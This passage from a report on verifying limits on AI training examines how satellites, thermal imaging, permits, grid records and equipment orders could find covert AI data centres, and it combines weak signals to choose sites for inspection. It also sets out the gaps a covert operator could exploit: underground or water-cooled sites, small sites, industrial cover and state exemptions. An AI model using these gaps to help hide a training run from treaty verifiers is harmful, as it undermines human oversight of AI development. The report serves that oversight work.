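A 100-megawatt site covering five hectares, about seven football pitches, gives off 2,000 watts of heat per square metre, roughly twice the strength of full sunlight. David Sailor, a geographer who has measured the heat around data centres in Phoenix, also puts the waste heat from concentrated sites in the thousands of watts per square metre, according to Hoodline's *Phoenix data centers turn desert blocks into digital hot zones* (2026).

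Most of the heat from a training run leaves as warm air, which thermal cameras detect poorly. To image the ground, these cameras have to measure infrared radiation at wavelengths that air hardly absorbs. Because air hardly absorbs these wavelengths, it also hardly emits them, so a column of warm air is almost invisible to the camera.

Radiation from warm surfaces is a small part of the total heat. If the entire five hectares were 10 degrees Celsius warmer than the surroundings, each square metre would give off about 60 watts of extra infrared, or 3 megawatts across the site. The remaining 97 megawatts would have to leave some other way.

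Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes Sailor's measurements at four Phoenix sites of 36 to 169 megawatts. The cooling equipment at such sites blows out air 8 to 14°C warmer than the surrounding air. At a difference of 11°C, a 100-megawatt site has to move about nine tonnes of air per second, which requires many fans. Between June and October 2025, the researchers drove cars fitted with temperature sensors upwind and downwind of the sites. The downwind air was on average 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer, and at most about 2.2°C warmer. They could detect the difference up to about 500 metres from the perimeter. An inspector could repeat this with a car and a good thermometer, but would first need a reason to check that site.

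Cooling towers make the heat even harder to see. They evaporate water, and the vapour can carry away a lot of heat without being much warmer than the surrounding air. Removing 100 megawatts by evaporation alone takes about 3,600 tonnes of water a day, or nearly one and a half Olympic swimming pools. In cold or humid weather, some of the vapour condenses into a white cloud that an ordinary camera can photograph.

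### What a thermal camera can resolve

The warm surfaces a thermal camera could detect are mainly equipment casings, transformers and parts of the roof. Whether they show up depends largely on pixel size, because the sensor records roughly the average temperature within each pixel. A pixel 100 metres across covers 10,000 square metres, so 1,000 square metres of surfaces 10 degrees warmer than their surroundings would fill a tenth of it and raise its reading by about 1 degree. With only 100 square metres of warm surface, the rise would be 0.1 degrees.

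A good sensor can measure a rise of 1 degree, since its noise is typically around a tenth of a degree. The bigger problem is that the roofs of two ordinary warehouses can differ by much more than that. In sunshine, a dark roof can be 20 or 30 degrees hotter than a white one, and bare metal emits so little infrared that it looks colder than it is. Night images are better, because roofs lose the sun's heat after dark while a data centre keeps producing its own. Comparing them with earlier night images of the same building also removes most of the difference due to materials.

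The table compares two public sources of thermal images with those of SatVu, a British company.

| Source | Pixel size | Area of one pixel | How often it sees a place | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9, American government satellites | 100 m | 10,000 m² | Every 8 days with both satellites, normally by day | Free archive since 2013 |
| ECOSTRESS, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station | About 70 m | About 5,000 m² | Every few days, at varying hours | Free archive since 2018 |
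| SatVu's HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | 12 m² | When a customer orders an image and the orbit allows | Commercial, since June 2026 |

Landsat's thermal images look sharper than they are. *High-Resolution Thermal Mapping and Simulation Scenarios for Land Cover Intervention Planning* (Poupard, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) mentions that distributors resample the data to a 30-metre grid, but that this adds no real detail. ECOSTRESS can take images at night, which helps, but the space station's orbit keeps it from imaging anywhere beyond about 54 degrees of latitude, which excludes Moscow and most of Russia.

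More than 800 SatVu pixels fit inside one Landsat pixel, and a single large chiller (a machine that cools water for the building) can fill two or three SatVu pixels. In December 2025, SatVu released an image of a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). The company says the heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the mine are active. SatVu sells these images, and its announcement doesn't give temperatures or compare the image with the mine's records.

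The image was probably about two years old, although SatVu described it as "near-real-time". eoPortal's *Satellite Vu* records that the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, launched in June 2023 and stopped working that December. Its replacement did not reach orbit until 30 March 2026, according to WMO OSCAR's *Satellite*, a World Meteorological Organization database entry. A verifier that relied on SatVu would have had no new images for more than two years, as Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* points out.

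The supply of thermal satellite images is now improving. HotSat-2 began commercial operations in June (SatNews, *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*, 2026), and the first images from HotSat-3 appeared in December (SatNews, *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises*, 2026). One satellite can photograph any place on Earth, but it takes several to photograph the same place frequently. The NATO Innovation Fund (2026), which has invested in SatVu, says three more satellites are under contract. HotSat-2 crosses the equator at noon on one side of its orbit and at midnight on the other, so it can in principle take the night images a verifier would want.

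Searching a whole country requires wide coverage as well as detailed images. Hydrosat (2026) has announced a constellation called Osiris that would combine high-resolution thermal images with daily coverage of large areas, but it is still a plan. Intelligence services may have better thermal satellites than any of these, though they don't publish the specifications.

### Checking whether a known site is running

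Thermal images are much more useful once the verifier has an address. In March 2026 the energy-data company SynMax flew a thermal drone over a data centre in Vineland, New Jersey. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that one 50-megawatt building had cooling units across its roof and that industry sources listed it as operating since October 2025, but the units were all cold. An analyst with only an ordinary photograph could easily have counted the building as a working data centre.

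A verifier would more often want to catch the opposite case, a building that gives off heat although its owner has declared it idle. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, describes a nuclear precedent, an experiment in which analysts combined thermal and ordinary satellite images and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating again. Similarly, SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) says that HotSat-2 imaged activity at a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the first fuel refined there from domestic crude.

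Thermal cameras also helped show which of xAI's turbines were running. But in all these cases the analysts already knew where to point the camera. A single image of a warm site also captures only one moment, so a verifier would need several to show that the site runs day and night.

### The dispute over data heat islands

Even a satellite with very large pixels could find data centres if they noticeably warmed the land for kilometres around, and *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) reports that they do. It uses NASA satellite data on a 500-metre grid to compare surface temperatures before and after the opening of 8,472 data centres outside dense urban areas. On average, the surface was about 2 degrees warmer after opening. The increase was still 1 degree 4.5 kilometres away, and some warming extended to 10 kilometres.

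Waste heat almost certainly did not cause the warming that Marinoni and colleagues found. The blogger Andy Masley tests this by assuming that all the heat from a 100-megawatt data centre goes into the ground within 1.6 kilometres. Spread over that circle of about 8 million square metres, the heat comes to 12.5 watts per square metre. An outdoor surface loses at least 10 more watts per square metre for every degree it warms, so the ground could warm by at most 1.25 degrees, compared with the roughly 1.5 degrees that Marinoni and colleagues found at that distance. In reality most of the heat rises or blows away, and Masley estimates that the true effect would be 0.02 to 0.05 degrees.

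New roofs and paving are a better explanation. Masley assumes that they are on average 20 degrees warmer than the grass they replace. If they covered 25,000 square metres, a tenth of a 500-metre pixel, they would raise its reading by 2 degrees even with no servers running. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, makes the same argument for the Uptime Institute, a data-centre standards body, and adds that most of the sites were only about 10 to 20 megawatts. Fortune (2026) reports similar criticism from independent researchers.

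The temperature jumps in the month when a data centre opens, well after builders clear the land and put up the roof. Masley admits to having no good explanation for this timing. But the jump doesn't fit waste heat either, because operators normally install and switch on servers over many months. The smallest change at any site was a rise of 0.3 degrees, which is also odd, since ordinary weather should have made at least some sites cooler than their five-year average.

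Marinoni and colleagues did not compare the data centres with new warehouses or shopping centres, the obvious way to separate the chips' effect from the building's. Until someone makes that comparison, a verifier should treat this kind of warming only as a sign of construction.

### Estimating power by counting fans

Ordinary satellite photographs avoid most of these problems because they show the cooling equipment directly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Half-metre resolution is enough to recognise most of them, but counting the small fans on a chiller takes 30-centimetre resolution or better.

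The fans also allow an estimate of the site's power. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The power of the computing equipment is then:

computing power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying the result by the usual factor of 1.2 to 1.4 gives the power of the whole site.

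An aerial photograph of one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. According to a permit for the building, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual rule.

The method is not always so accurate. Specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another capacity figure, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same figures, so its errors at unfamiliar sites could be larger.

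An analyst who misidentifies the equipment can make a much larger error. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's data centre in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. The fans turned out to belong to air-cooled condensers, which remove far less heat for their size.

Fan counts also measure capacity rather than use. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a photograph does not show how fast the fans are turning, and operators normally install spare units. This matters less to a verifier than to an energy analyst, because a building that its owner has declared as a warehouse has no need for 100 megawatts of cooling, however much power it draws on the day of the photograph.

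Some data centres have no obvious fans to count. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no fans visible from above. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each rack, but a covert operator might accept less power per rack to avoid having visible fans.

### How cooling equipment changes with size

Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the equipment becomes more ordinary as sites get smaller.

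| Computing load | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it appears in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Cooling towers serve 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 m², but only 3% of smaller ones |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
| 100 kW | Two to six small cooling units with outdoor condensers | Similar air-conditioning units serve 43% of commercial buildings |

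At 10 megawatts, the best clue is cooling equipment that is too large for the building. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, but cooling towers that large normally serve buildings many times bigger. At 1 megawatt the mismatch largely disappears, because a row of chillers is ordinary on a mid-size commercial building. At 100 kilowatts the whole site fits into a 12-metre container.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite only one test of these limits, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. In the test, it identified every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

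This result is the main evidence for the common claim that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, but it is fairly weak. Four misses are too few to estimate a failure rate, and none of the four was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on one open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They apply the threshold only to sites that nobody has tried to hide.

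False alarms could be just as important in a search of a whole country. A program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States would give analysts 5,900 false alarms to check. A large intelligence service could do that if a closer look at the photograph settled most cases, but not if each one needed an inspection.

A site below the 10-megawatt threshold can also do more computing as chips improve. With liquid-cooled Blackwell servers, a site just below it could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight months.

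### Searching without an address

Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from news reports, company announcements, social media or existing databases before looking for the building in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, its researchers looked for freshly cleared land there and found buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana.

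Using this method, Epoch AI estimates that it had covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity by December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, so the figure does not measure what a determined search could find. But most owners of these sites were not hiding them, and many had publicised their projects, whereas a verifier looking for a covert site would have no announcements to use.

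Cost is a further obstacle for anyone without their own satellites. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At $15, imaging all of China once would cost more than $140 million. A verifier could save most of that by skipping deserts and mountains, but might then miss a site that an operator had put there to avoid detection.

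### Watching construction at Ajman

Satellite photographs are most useful while a site is under construction, because the changes are large and happen in a predictable order. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, which the company Khazna announced in October 2024.

In its first announcement, on 15 October, Khazna accurately said that work had begun. An image from the day before showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel appeared to be nearing completion only in August. Khazna had also promised that the data centre would operate by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it said the initial phase would be completed in December 2026.

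The case shows that an outsider can check an owner's statements about a building without entering it. In the months before the roof goes on, the foundations may even show where the rows of computers will stand. A large data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so a verifier that collects images regularly will have many chances to see it under construction.

Recognising the building's purpose is harder. In an image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, the site had only temporary storage units and two fenced construction yards. The analysts could identify these as the start of a data centre because Khazna later announced what it was building. Cooling equipment and the substation are installed late in construction, so a verifier without such an announcement might not learn what the building was for until shortly before it opened.

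### Underground sites, water cooling and industrial settings

Putting a site underground hides the building, but its operators still have to get rid of the heat. Rock conducts heat too slowly to carry much of it away. If the temperature fell by 20 degrees across 20 metres of rock, only about 3 watts would pass through each square metre, so removing 100 megawatts would take more than 30 square kilometres of rock. Air shafts or water pipes therefore have to reach the surface. Excavation is also expensive and slow, and satellites can photograph the excavated rock, new roads and power lines during the work.

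A site cooled with river, lake or sea water needs an intake, pumps and an outlet instead of fans and towers, and it discharges warm water. Removing 100 megawatts of heat takes about 2.4 cubic metres of water a second if the water warms by 10 degrees. The discharge is easier to spot with a thermal camera than a warm roof is, because the surrounding water is all at nearly the same temperature. But the warm patch fades quickly. Once the discharge has mixed into a river that carries 100 cubic metres a second, it warms the river by only about 0.24 degrees. Power stations and many factories also discharge warm water, so the verifier would still have to work out which kind of site was responsible.

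At an industrial site, most of what a satellite can see has an ordinary explanation. A factory may already have a substation, chillers and hot roofs, and an 800-megawatt smelter gives off hundreds of megawatts of heat even without AI chips. Smelter monitoring tracks the activity of the whole plant, so it would be unlikely to isolate the extra heat from chips. The most useful evidence is a change that the factory's business does not explain, such as a new row of cooling towers at a plant whose process needs none.

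Older images can help date such a change. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images every few days with 10-metre detail, which is enough to show cleared land and new buildings but not individual chillers. Commercial archives are sharper but have longer gaps. A site of a few megawatts in an existing building might need no construction beyond a few more rooftop chillers, which an analyst would be unlikely to notice without another reason to look at that building.

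## Permits, equipment orders and grid connection records

An analyst searching satellite images needs a reason to examine one building rather than another, and official documents can provide it. A new power supply normally produces a series of these documents, starting years before it carries any load. Separate organisations hold them, so an operator who hides one record still has to hide the others.

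### The documents and who holds them

The table describes ordinary civilian projects. The lead times are approximate and assume new construction.

| Document | Who holds it | Public in the United States? | Public in China? | Time before operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | County registry; Chinese land bureau | Yes, but often in a shell company's name | Usually | 1.5–4 years |
| Grid connection request | Utility or grid operator | Mostly as regional totals | No | 1–7 years |
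| Environmental assessment | Environmental agency | Yes, but many private projects need none | Usually, unless the project is secret | 1–3 years |
| Air permit | State or local regulator; Chinese environment bureau | Often online, otherwise on request | Usually | 6 months–2 years |
| Building permit | City or county; Chinese construction bureau | Usually | Often | 1–2 years |
| Orders for transformers and turbines | Buyer and manufacturer | Only if a company announces them | State buyers often publish tenders | Months for small units, 2–7 years for large ones |
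| Test and start-up notices | Utility and air regulator | Sometimes, on request | Sometimes | Weeks before to months after |

Few projects produce the whole set, and a hurried one can shorten the sequence drastically, as xAI did at Southaven.

The grid connection request is often the first document to give a site's power in megawatts. It can appear very early because grid connections can take years. Connecting a data centre in northern Virginia takes up to seven years, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a study by the energy-data company Cleanview. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) reports that the grid works in parts of China take longer to complete than the data centre itself.

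Outsiders can see only totals for grid connections in Texas, according to *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, by the unofficial tracker lli-radar. Large users had asked to connect more than 438,000 megawatts by mid-2026, about five times the record peak demand of the state's main grid, according to its operator, ERCOT (2026). By lli-radar's count, ERCOT had approved 9,042 megawatts to switch on by March and observed 3,883 operating. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that developers may be filing several requests and waiting to see which succeeds. Inspectors with access to the individual files would therefore do better to start with the connections that ERCOT has approved to switch on, which are about 2% of the capacity requested.

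American regulators are pushing for more disclosure for reasons unrelated to AI treaties. Walton (2026) reports that ERCOT planned to audit hundreds of data-centre proposals by 10 December. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. FERC wants them to post searchable data on individual loads before they connect, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. It also wants connection studies to take 60 to 90 days instead of the roughly nine months some now take, which would give a verifier less warning.

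Grid connection rules for large loads would miss many covert sites. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) proposes to define a large load as at least 50 megawatts, and leaves out sites that share a connection with their own power plant. ERCOT's threshold is 75 megawatts, so a 10-megawatt site falls far below both.

### What an air permit reveals

Air permits are probably the most useful of the public documents. Even a data centre on grid power normally needs one, because it keeps diesel generators as backup. Epoch AI uses the applications to learn how many generators a site will have and how large they are. The generators' total capacity is often close to the site's peak load, although some of the biggest AI sites now install much less. An application may also include the site's address, owner and blueprints.

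Public access to permit applications is patchier for smaller polluters. A plant that promises to emit less than 100 tons a year of each regulated pollutant can usually apply for a "minor source" permit. In most states the public cannot review or comment on these applications, according to Sierra Club's *Amazon's Secret Coal Plant in Northern Virginia* (2026). At the emission rate researchers estimated from satellite data for Southaven, a 10-megawatt turbine plant without exhaust treatment would emit about 90 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just under the limit.

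Much larger plants can qualify for simplified permits too. In 2024 the developers of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, got permission this way for 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators, with no environmental study or public notice, The Texas Tribune reports. The turbines have a combined capacity of 360 megawatts. In 2025 Ohio created a 45-day approval process for on-site power plants, with no public notice or hearing, according to Thomas.

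### What investigators have found

Cleanview traced more than 500 planned American data centres from documents like these. Its *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that no public list existed and that developers often used shell companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. Three people spent most of a summer going through state air permits, California's environmental archives, stock-market filings and news reports of county meetings. In a Texas permit database they found 312 pages about the Stargate project, filed under the name Longhorn Data Center. Finding one project in a permit file sometimes led them to another 20 on the developer's website.

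Those 20 were easy to find because the developer wanted tenants. Cleanview's total, like Epoch AI's coverage figure, is therefore weak evidence about hidden sites. The permits are more relevant, because even a secretive private project may need one.

Permits also help to check a site's size. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building at Abilene, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. But a permit describes a plan that may change. Epoch AI also warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts, and that local governments differ in what they publish.

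In Bloomberg's 2025 investigation, the best known of this kind in China, reporters read investment approvals, tenders and company filings. They found plans for 39 data centres, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, that would use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in total, all barred by American rules from export to China. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* summarises the findings. About 80,500 of the chips were to go to one state-owned data centre in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. Under the assumptions used earlier for the H100, that site would draw about 130 megawatts and could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks.

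People familiar with American government investigations told Bloomberg that they had not known of these projects and doubted that any smuggling network could supply so many chips. Two former senior officials thought China had about 25,000 banned chips in total, a small fraction of Epoch AI's later estimate. Still, Bloomberg found no proof that the chips in the plans had arrived. The documents showed what the developers intended to build and where, so an analyst would have known which sites to photograph.

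Even Chinese military bodies have published procurement documents. A medical university of the Chinese air force issued a tender for eight of Nvidia's restricted H200 chips in August 2025, according to Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips*, which draws on more than 100 tenders and academic papers. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used government contracts to study a state telecoms company with at least four data centres in Xinjiang.

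These cases probably overstate what a verifier would find under an AI agreement. The buyers were evading American export controls, which are not Chinese law, so local officials had little reason to hide the projects and some reason to publicise them to investors. If China had signed a cap on training, the same documents would be evidence against its own government, which could order officials to stop publishing them.

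### Manufacturers' order books

A state has less control over the records of a foreign manufacturer. GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries hold roughly 80% of the market for the largest and most efficient gas turbines, according to Thomas. The market for smaller equipment is also concentrated. At American data centres with their own power plants, five manufacturers, led by Caterpillar and GE Vernova, account for 94% of the capacity that Thomas could trace to a maker.

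A turbine maker's files typically list the buyer, delivery address, serial numbers and date. They can give many months of warning. Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, ordered ten turbines in December 2024 and finished installing them in January 2026. Makers also sell spare parts and maintenance for years, which creates more records, though a covert run of a few months might end before the turbines needed either.

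Large transformers offer a similar check. Manufacturers build them to order for a particular voltage and load, and delivery commonly takes two years or more. One that can supply 100 megawatts weighs on the order of 100 tonnes, so moving it takes a special vehicle and usually a road permit.

Manufacturers do not have to report sales of turbines and transformers to a verifier today. An agreement could require them to, much as many states already report exports of specialised nuclear equipment to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But nuclear equipment has few buyers, while turbines and transformers go to thousands of ordinary power stations and factories. An order would therefore be suspicious only if the buyer could not say what the equipment was for, or if inspectors failed to find it at the delivery address.

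Checking equipment orders is least effective against a country that makes its own equipment. China is the world's largest producer of transformers and builds diesel and gas engines in large numbers. The state-owned manufacturer Dongfang Electric has had a 50-megawatt gas turbine of its own design in commercial operation since 2023, and two of those would supply a 100-megawatt site. A covert run by the Chinese government might therefore not appear in foreign order books. The check is much more effective against the many smaller countries that have to import their turbines.

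Equipment that has already been delivered is hard to track in any country. GE Vernova has shipped more than 350 of its 35-megawatt trailer-mounted turbines worldwide, and three of them could supply 100 megawatts. The company knows where it delivered each turbine but may not know who has it now.

A market in used and surplus machines has also grown up around the data-centre boom. Thomas describes how the developer Fermi America bought three used gas turbines from an industrial site in New Jersey, plus six new ones that a gas-export company had ordered for another project. ProEnergy rebuilds old Boeing 747 engines as 50-megawatt generators. The original maker's books would not show any of these sales as a new order for a data centre. A verifier would also need the resale and shipping records, which are scattered among many small dealers.

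### Secret state projects

The main objection to relying on documents is that a government can exempt its own project from the rules that create them. China's environmental assessment law lets the authorities withhold reports on secret projects. In the United States, the president can exempt plants from some air-pollution rules on national-security grounds. Grist's *These data center developers asked Trump for an exemption from pollution rules* reports that the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, examined more than 500 requests for such exemptions and found that the government had granted roughly a third.

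A state can exempt its own project from permits, so the lack of a permit is not evidence that no site exists. But an exempt project can still leave other documents, as a Chinese military reactor did.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California were studying a mountain site near Leshan, in Sichuan, because they suspected that China was building a reactor there to make plutonium or tritium for weapons. ABC News' *Research reveals China has built prototype nuclear reactor to power aircraft carrier* describes how satellite images, project tenders, personnel files and environmental studies led them to conclude in 2024 that the reactor was instead a prototype for a large warship. One document showed that the institute responsible for aircraft carriers had bought reactor equipment "intended for installation on a large surface warship".

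A publicly available environmental report described the project as "national defence-related", according to The Korea Times (2024). The evidence also included a citizen's complaint about construction noise and dust, according to Manila Bulletin's *Satellite images and documents indicate China working on nuclear propulsion* (2024).

Scher and Thiergart argue that a state might be able to power 100,000 H100s covertly, since the chips need about 130 megawatts and reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds. But outsiders worked out the purpose of the plant at Leshan, a land-based reactor of the same general kind, largely from paperwork.

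Similar searches may not always succeed. The researchers already knew where to look, because the site belonged to China's main nuclear power institute. Their satellite images went back to 2020, and a covert training run could be over in far less time. China was also not breaking any agreement by building the reactor, so it had less reason to be careful than a state hiding a violation would. Nobody knows how many secret projects have left no public documents.

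### Contractors, workers and private violators

The people who build and run a site know about it whether or not anyone files a permit. Scher and colleagues say investigators could interview researchers, data-centre operators, cooling technicians and equipment vendors, among others. They expect some to come forward, since states would probably sign such an agreement only if many people were already worried about AI. Baker and colleagues add that suppliers' public statements and private documents could reveal hidden data centres, because a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips.

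Scher and colleagues would use interviews only to supplement other methods, and a worker in an authoritarian state may risk prison by talking. Koopmanschap and Barten note that small sites employ fewer people. A site like Microsoft's in Wisconsin needs thousands of builders, but a few electricians and cooling contractors could fit out a 3-megawatt site in an existing building. They might never learn what the computers were for.

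A private company that breaks the cap is in a much weaker position than a government, because it cannot exempt itself. The Utah developer Novva asked for a presidential exemption to run 96 diesel generators without limits, because its state permit allowed each only 42 hours a year. Novva's chief executive says that the government never replied, and Grist obtained the request under the Freedom of Information Act. A company hiding a training run would be very unlikely to risk that kind of disclosure, so it would have to obey the limit on generator hours or break a second law.

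A developer can run generators without permits for a time. At Vineland, New Jersey, the developer DataOne applied for permission to run more than 30 gas engines. Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* reports that the state found several deficiencies in the application and that DataOne withdrew it in May 2026. Common Dreams reports that a thermal drone filmed 45 generators running at once without permits that August.

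The generators ran without the permit, but its absence gave the authorities a reason to act regardless of what the computers were doing. Air regulators can usually enter a site to inspect its equipment without proving that anyone is training a model. That power is of little use if the company draws its electricity from the grid and holds valid permits for its backup generators. Its paperwork would then be in order, and the company would not have to state in it what the chips were computing.

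## Combining weak signs and choosing where to inspect

A new substation or a row of cooling units justifies a closer look at a site but doesn't prove that it hosts a covert training run, because most sites with such equipment don't. Inspectors can visit only a limited number of sites, so a verifier has to combine several weak signs to decide which ones to visit.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a country has 2,000 sites that draw heavy power around the clock, and one of them is a covert training site. An analyst checks satellite images of all 2,000 for the kind of cooling equipment that data centres use. This test flags a covert site 95% of the time and an innocent one 5% of the time. It will probably flag the covert site, but it will also flag about 100 innocent ones, so each flagged site has only about a 1% chance of being the covert one.

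The analyst then checks permits and equipment orders for purchases that the owner's business does not explain. This check flags 90% of covert sites and 2% of innocent ones.

| Stage | Innocent sites left | Chance that the covert site is still on the list | Chance that a listed site is the covert one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 1,999 | 100% | 0.05% |
| After the image test | 100 | 95% | 1% |
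| After both tests | 2 | 86% | 30% |
| After another test as good as the records test | 0.04 | 77% | 95% |

The calculation follows a simple rule:

odds after a test = odds before it × detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate

The image test multiplies the odds by 19 and the records test by 45, so the odds that a site failing both is the covert one rise from 1:1,999 to about 3:7. But each additional test that a site must fail to stay on the list also makes it more likely that the covert site will be dropped.

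A 30% chance is enough to justify a visit. For comparison, the Spanish utility Endesa found electricity theft in about 17% of its 428,000 inspections in 2024, according to figures Parshall collected. But the 30% assumes that a covert site exists. If the analyst thought there was only a one-in-ten chance of that, the chance of finding it on a visit would fall to about 4%.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that an innocent site that trips one is no more likely than other innocent sites to trip the other. The records test alone would flag about 40 innocent sites. If the tests were independent, only two of those would also be among the 100 that the image test flags. But a cryptocurrency mine has cooling fans and has bought large transformers, so it could easily trip both. If 30 innocent sites tripped both, a site flagged by both would have about a 3% chance of being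 the covert one, not 30%.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity data as independent. Although the instruments are independent, the signs they detect can occur together in an innocent building, because a lawful data centre has both a steady load and a lot of cooling. Comparing a factory's electricity use with its sales would add more, since it tests whether the declared business accounts for the power.

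The false-alarm rate may be wrong. Parshall applied a standard statistical test to recordings from a laboratory's power line, with a threshold meant to produce about one false alarm in 1,000 hours. The test raised false alarms in 37 to 110 of 120 hours, because the ordinary load varied far more from hour to hour than the test assumed. If both tests in the example raised three times as many false alarms as expected, the 30% would fall below 5%.

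### Lawful loads that look similar

Two thousand is an invented number, but a large industrial country could plausibly have that many steady heavy loads. The table gives rough counts of the main kinds.

| Lawful load | Number | How a verifier might rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres above 10 MW | 335–1,325 worldwide | Check it against the declared sites, then verify what the chips do |
| Data centres above 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 worldwide | The same, if the agreement makes owners declare sites this small |
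| Cryptocurrency mines | 137 identified in the United States, some as large as 500 MW | Look inside, since Bitcoin mining machines cannot train AI models |
| Industrial sites of 150 MW or more | About 50 in the United States | Compare electricity use with materials and output |
| Chemical plants | More than 10,000 in the United States, mostly well below 10 MW | The same |
| Hospitals | About 6,000 in the United States, mostly well below 10 MW | Compare electricity use with the number of beds |
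| Commercial buildings with a computer room | About 116,000 in the United States | Check whether the load is too large for an office's own servers |

The data-centre figures come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite. These figures are probably too low, because they omit many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves, and the industry has grown quickly since then.

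Declared data centres are the easiest to rule out in a search for undeclared sites, because their owners have already said where they are. The remaining candidates are mostly factories and large buildings, whose owners have no reason to declare anything under an AI agreement.

### What each method can find at different sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten rated four ways to find a data centre that nobody is trying to hide. The sizes are in H100-equivalents.

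| Method | What the verifier needs | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No permission | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Access to the airspace | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Electricity records | The utility's cooperation | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| Documents and human sources | Varies | Works | Works | Partly works | Partly works |

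They expect satellites, aircraft and electricity records to be only partly effective at detecting an actively concealed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and to fail at 10,000 or fewer. They look to whistleblowers to reveal some of the sites these methods miss.

*Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten's summary of their study, concludes that a pause on AI development seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that concealment may raise this number. But the number of chips a run needs depends on how long the operator can wait. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s would finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about two months and a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 19 months.

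The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the satellite row is based largely on Clymer's small test. The rating for electricity records at 100 H100-equivalents looks too pessimistic for a domestic verifier, because Parshall's data suggest that few mid-size businesses have a load as flat as a training site's.

### The rhythm of a training run

Once the verifier has a short list of suspected sites, it can measure them more closely. In conventional training, the chips calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Kimpson and colleagues assume a large run repeats this cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. The chips calculate for 55 to 80% of each cycle, and their power draw falls by about 30% while they exchange results.

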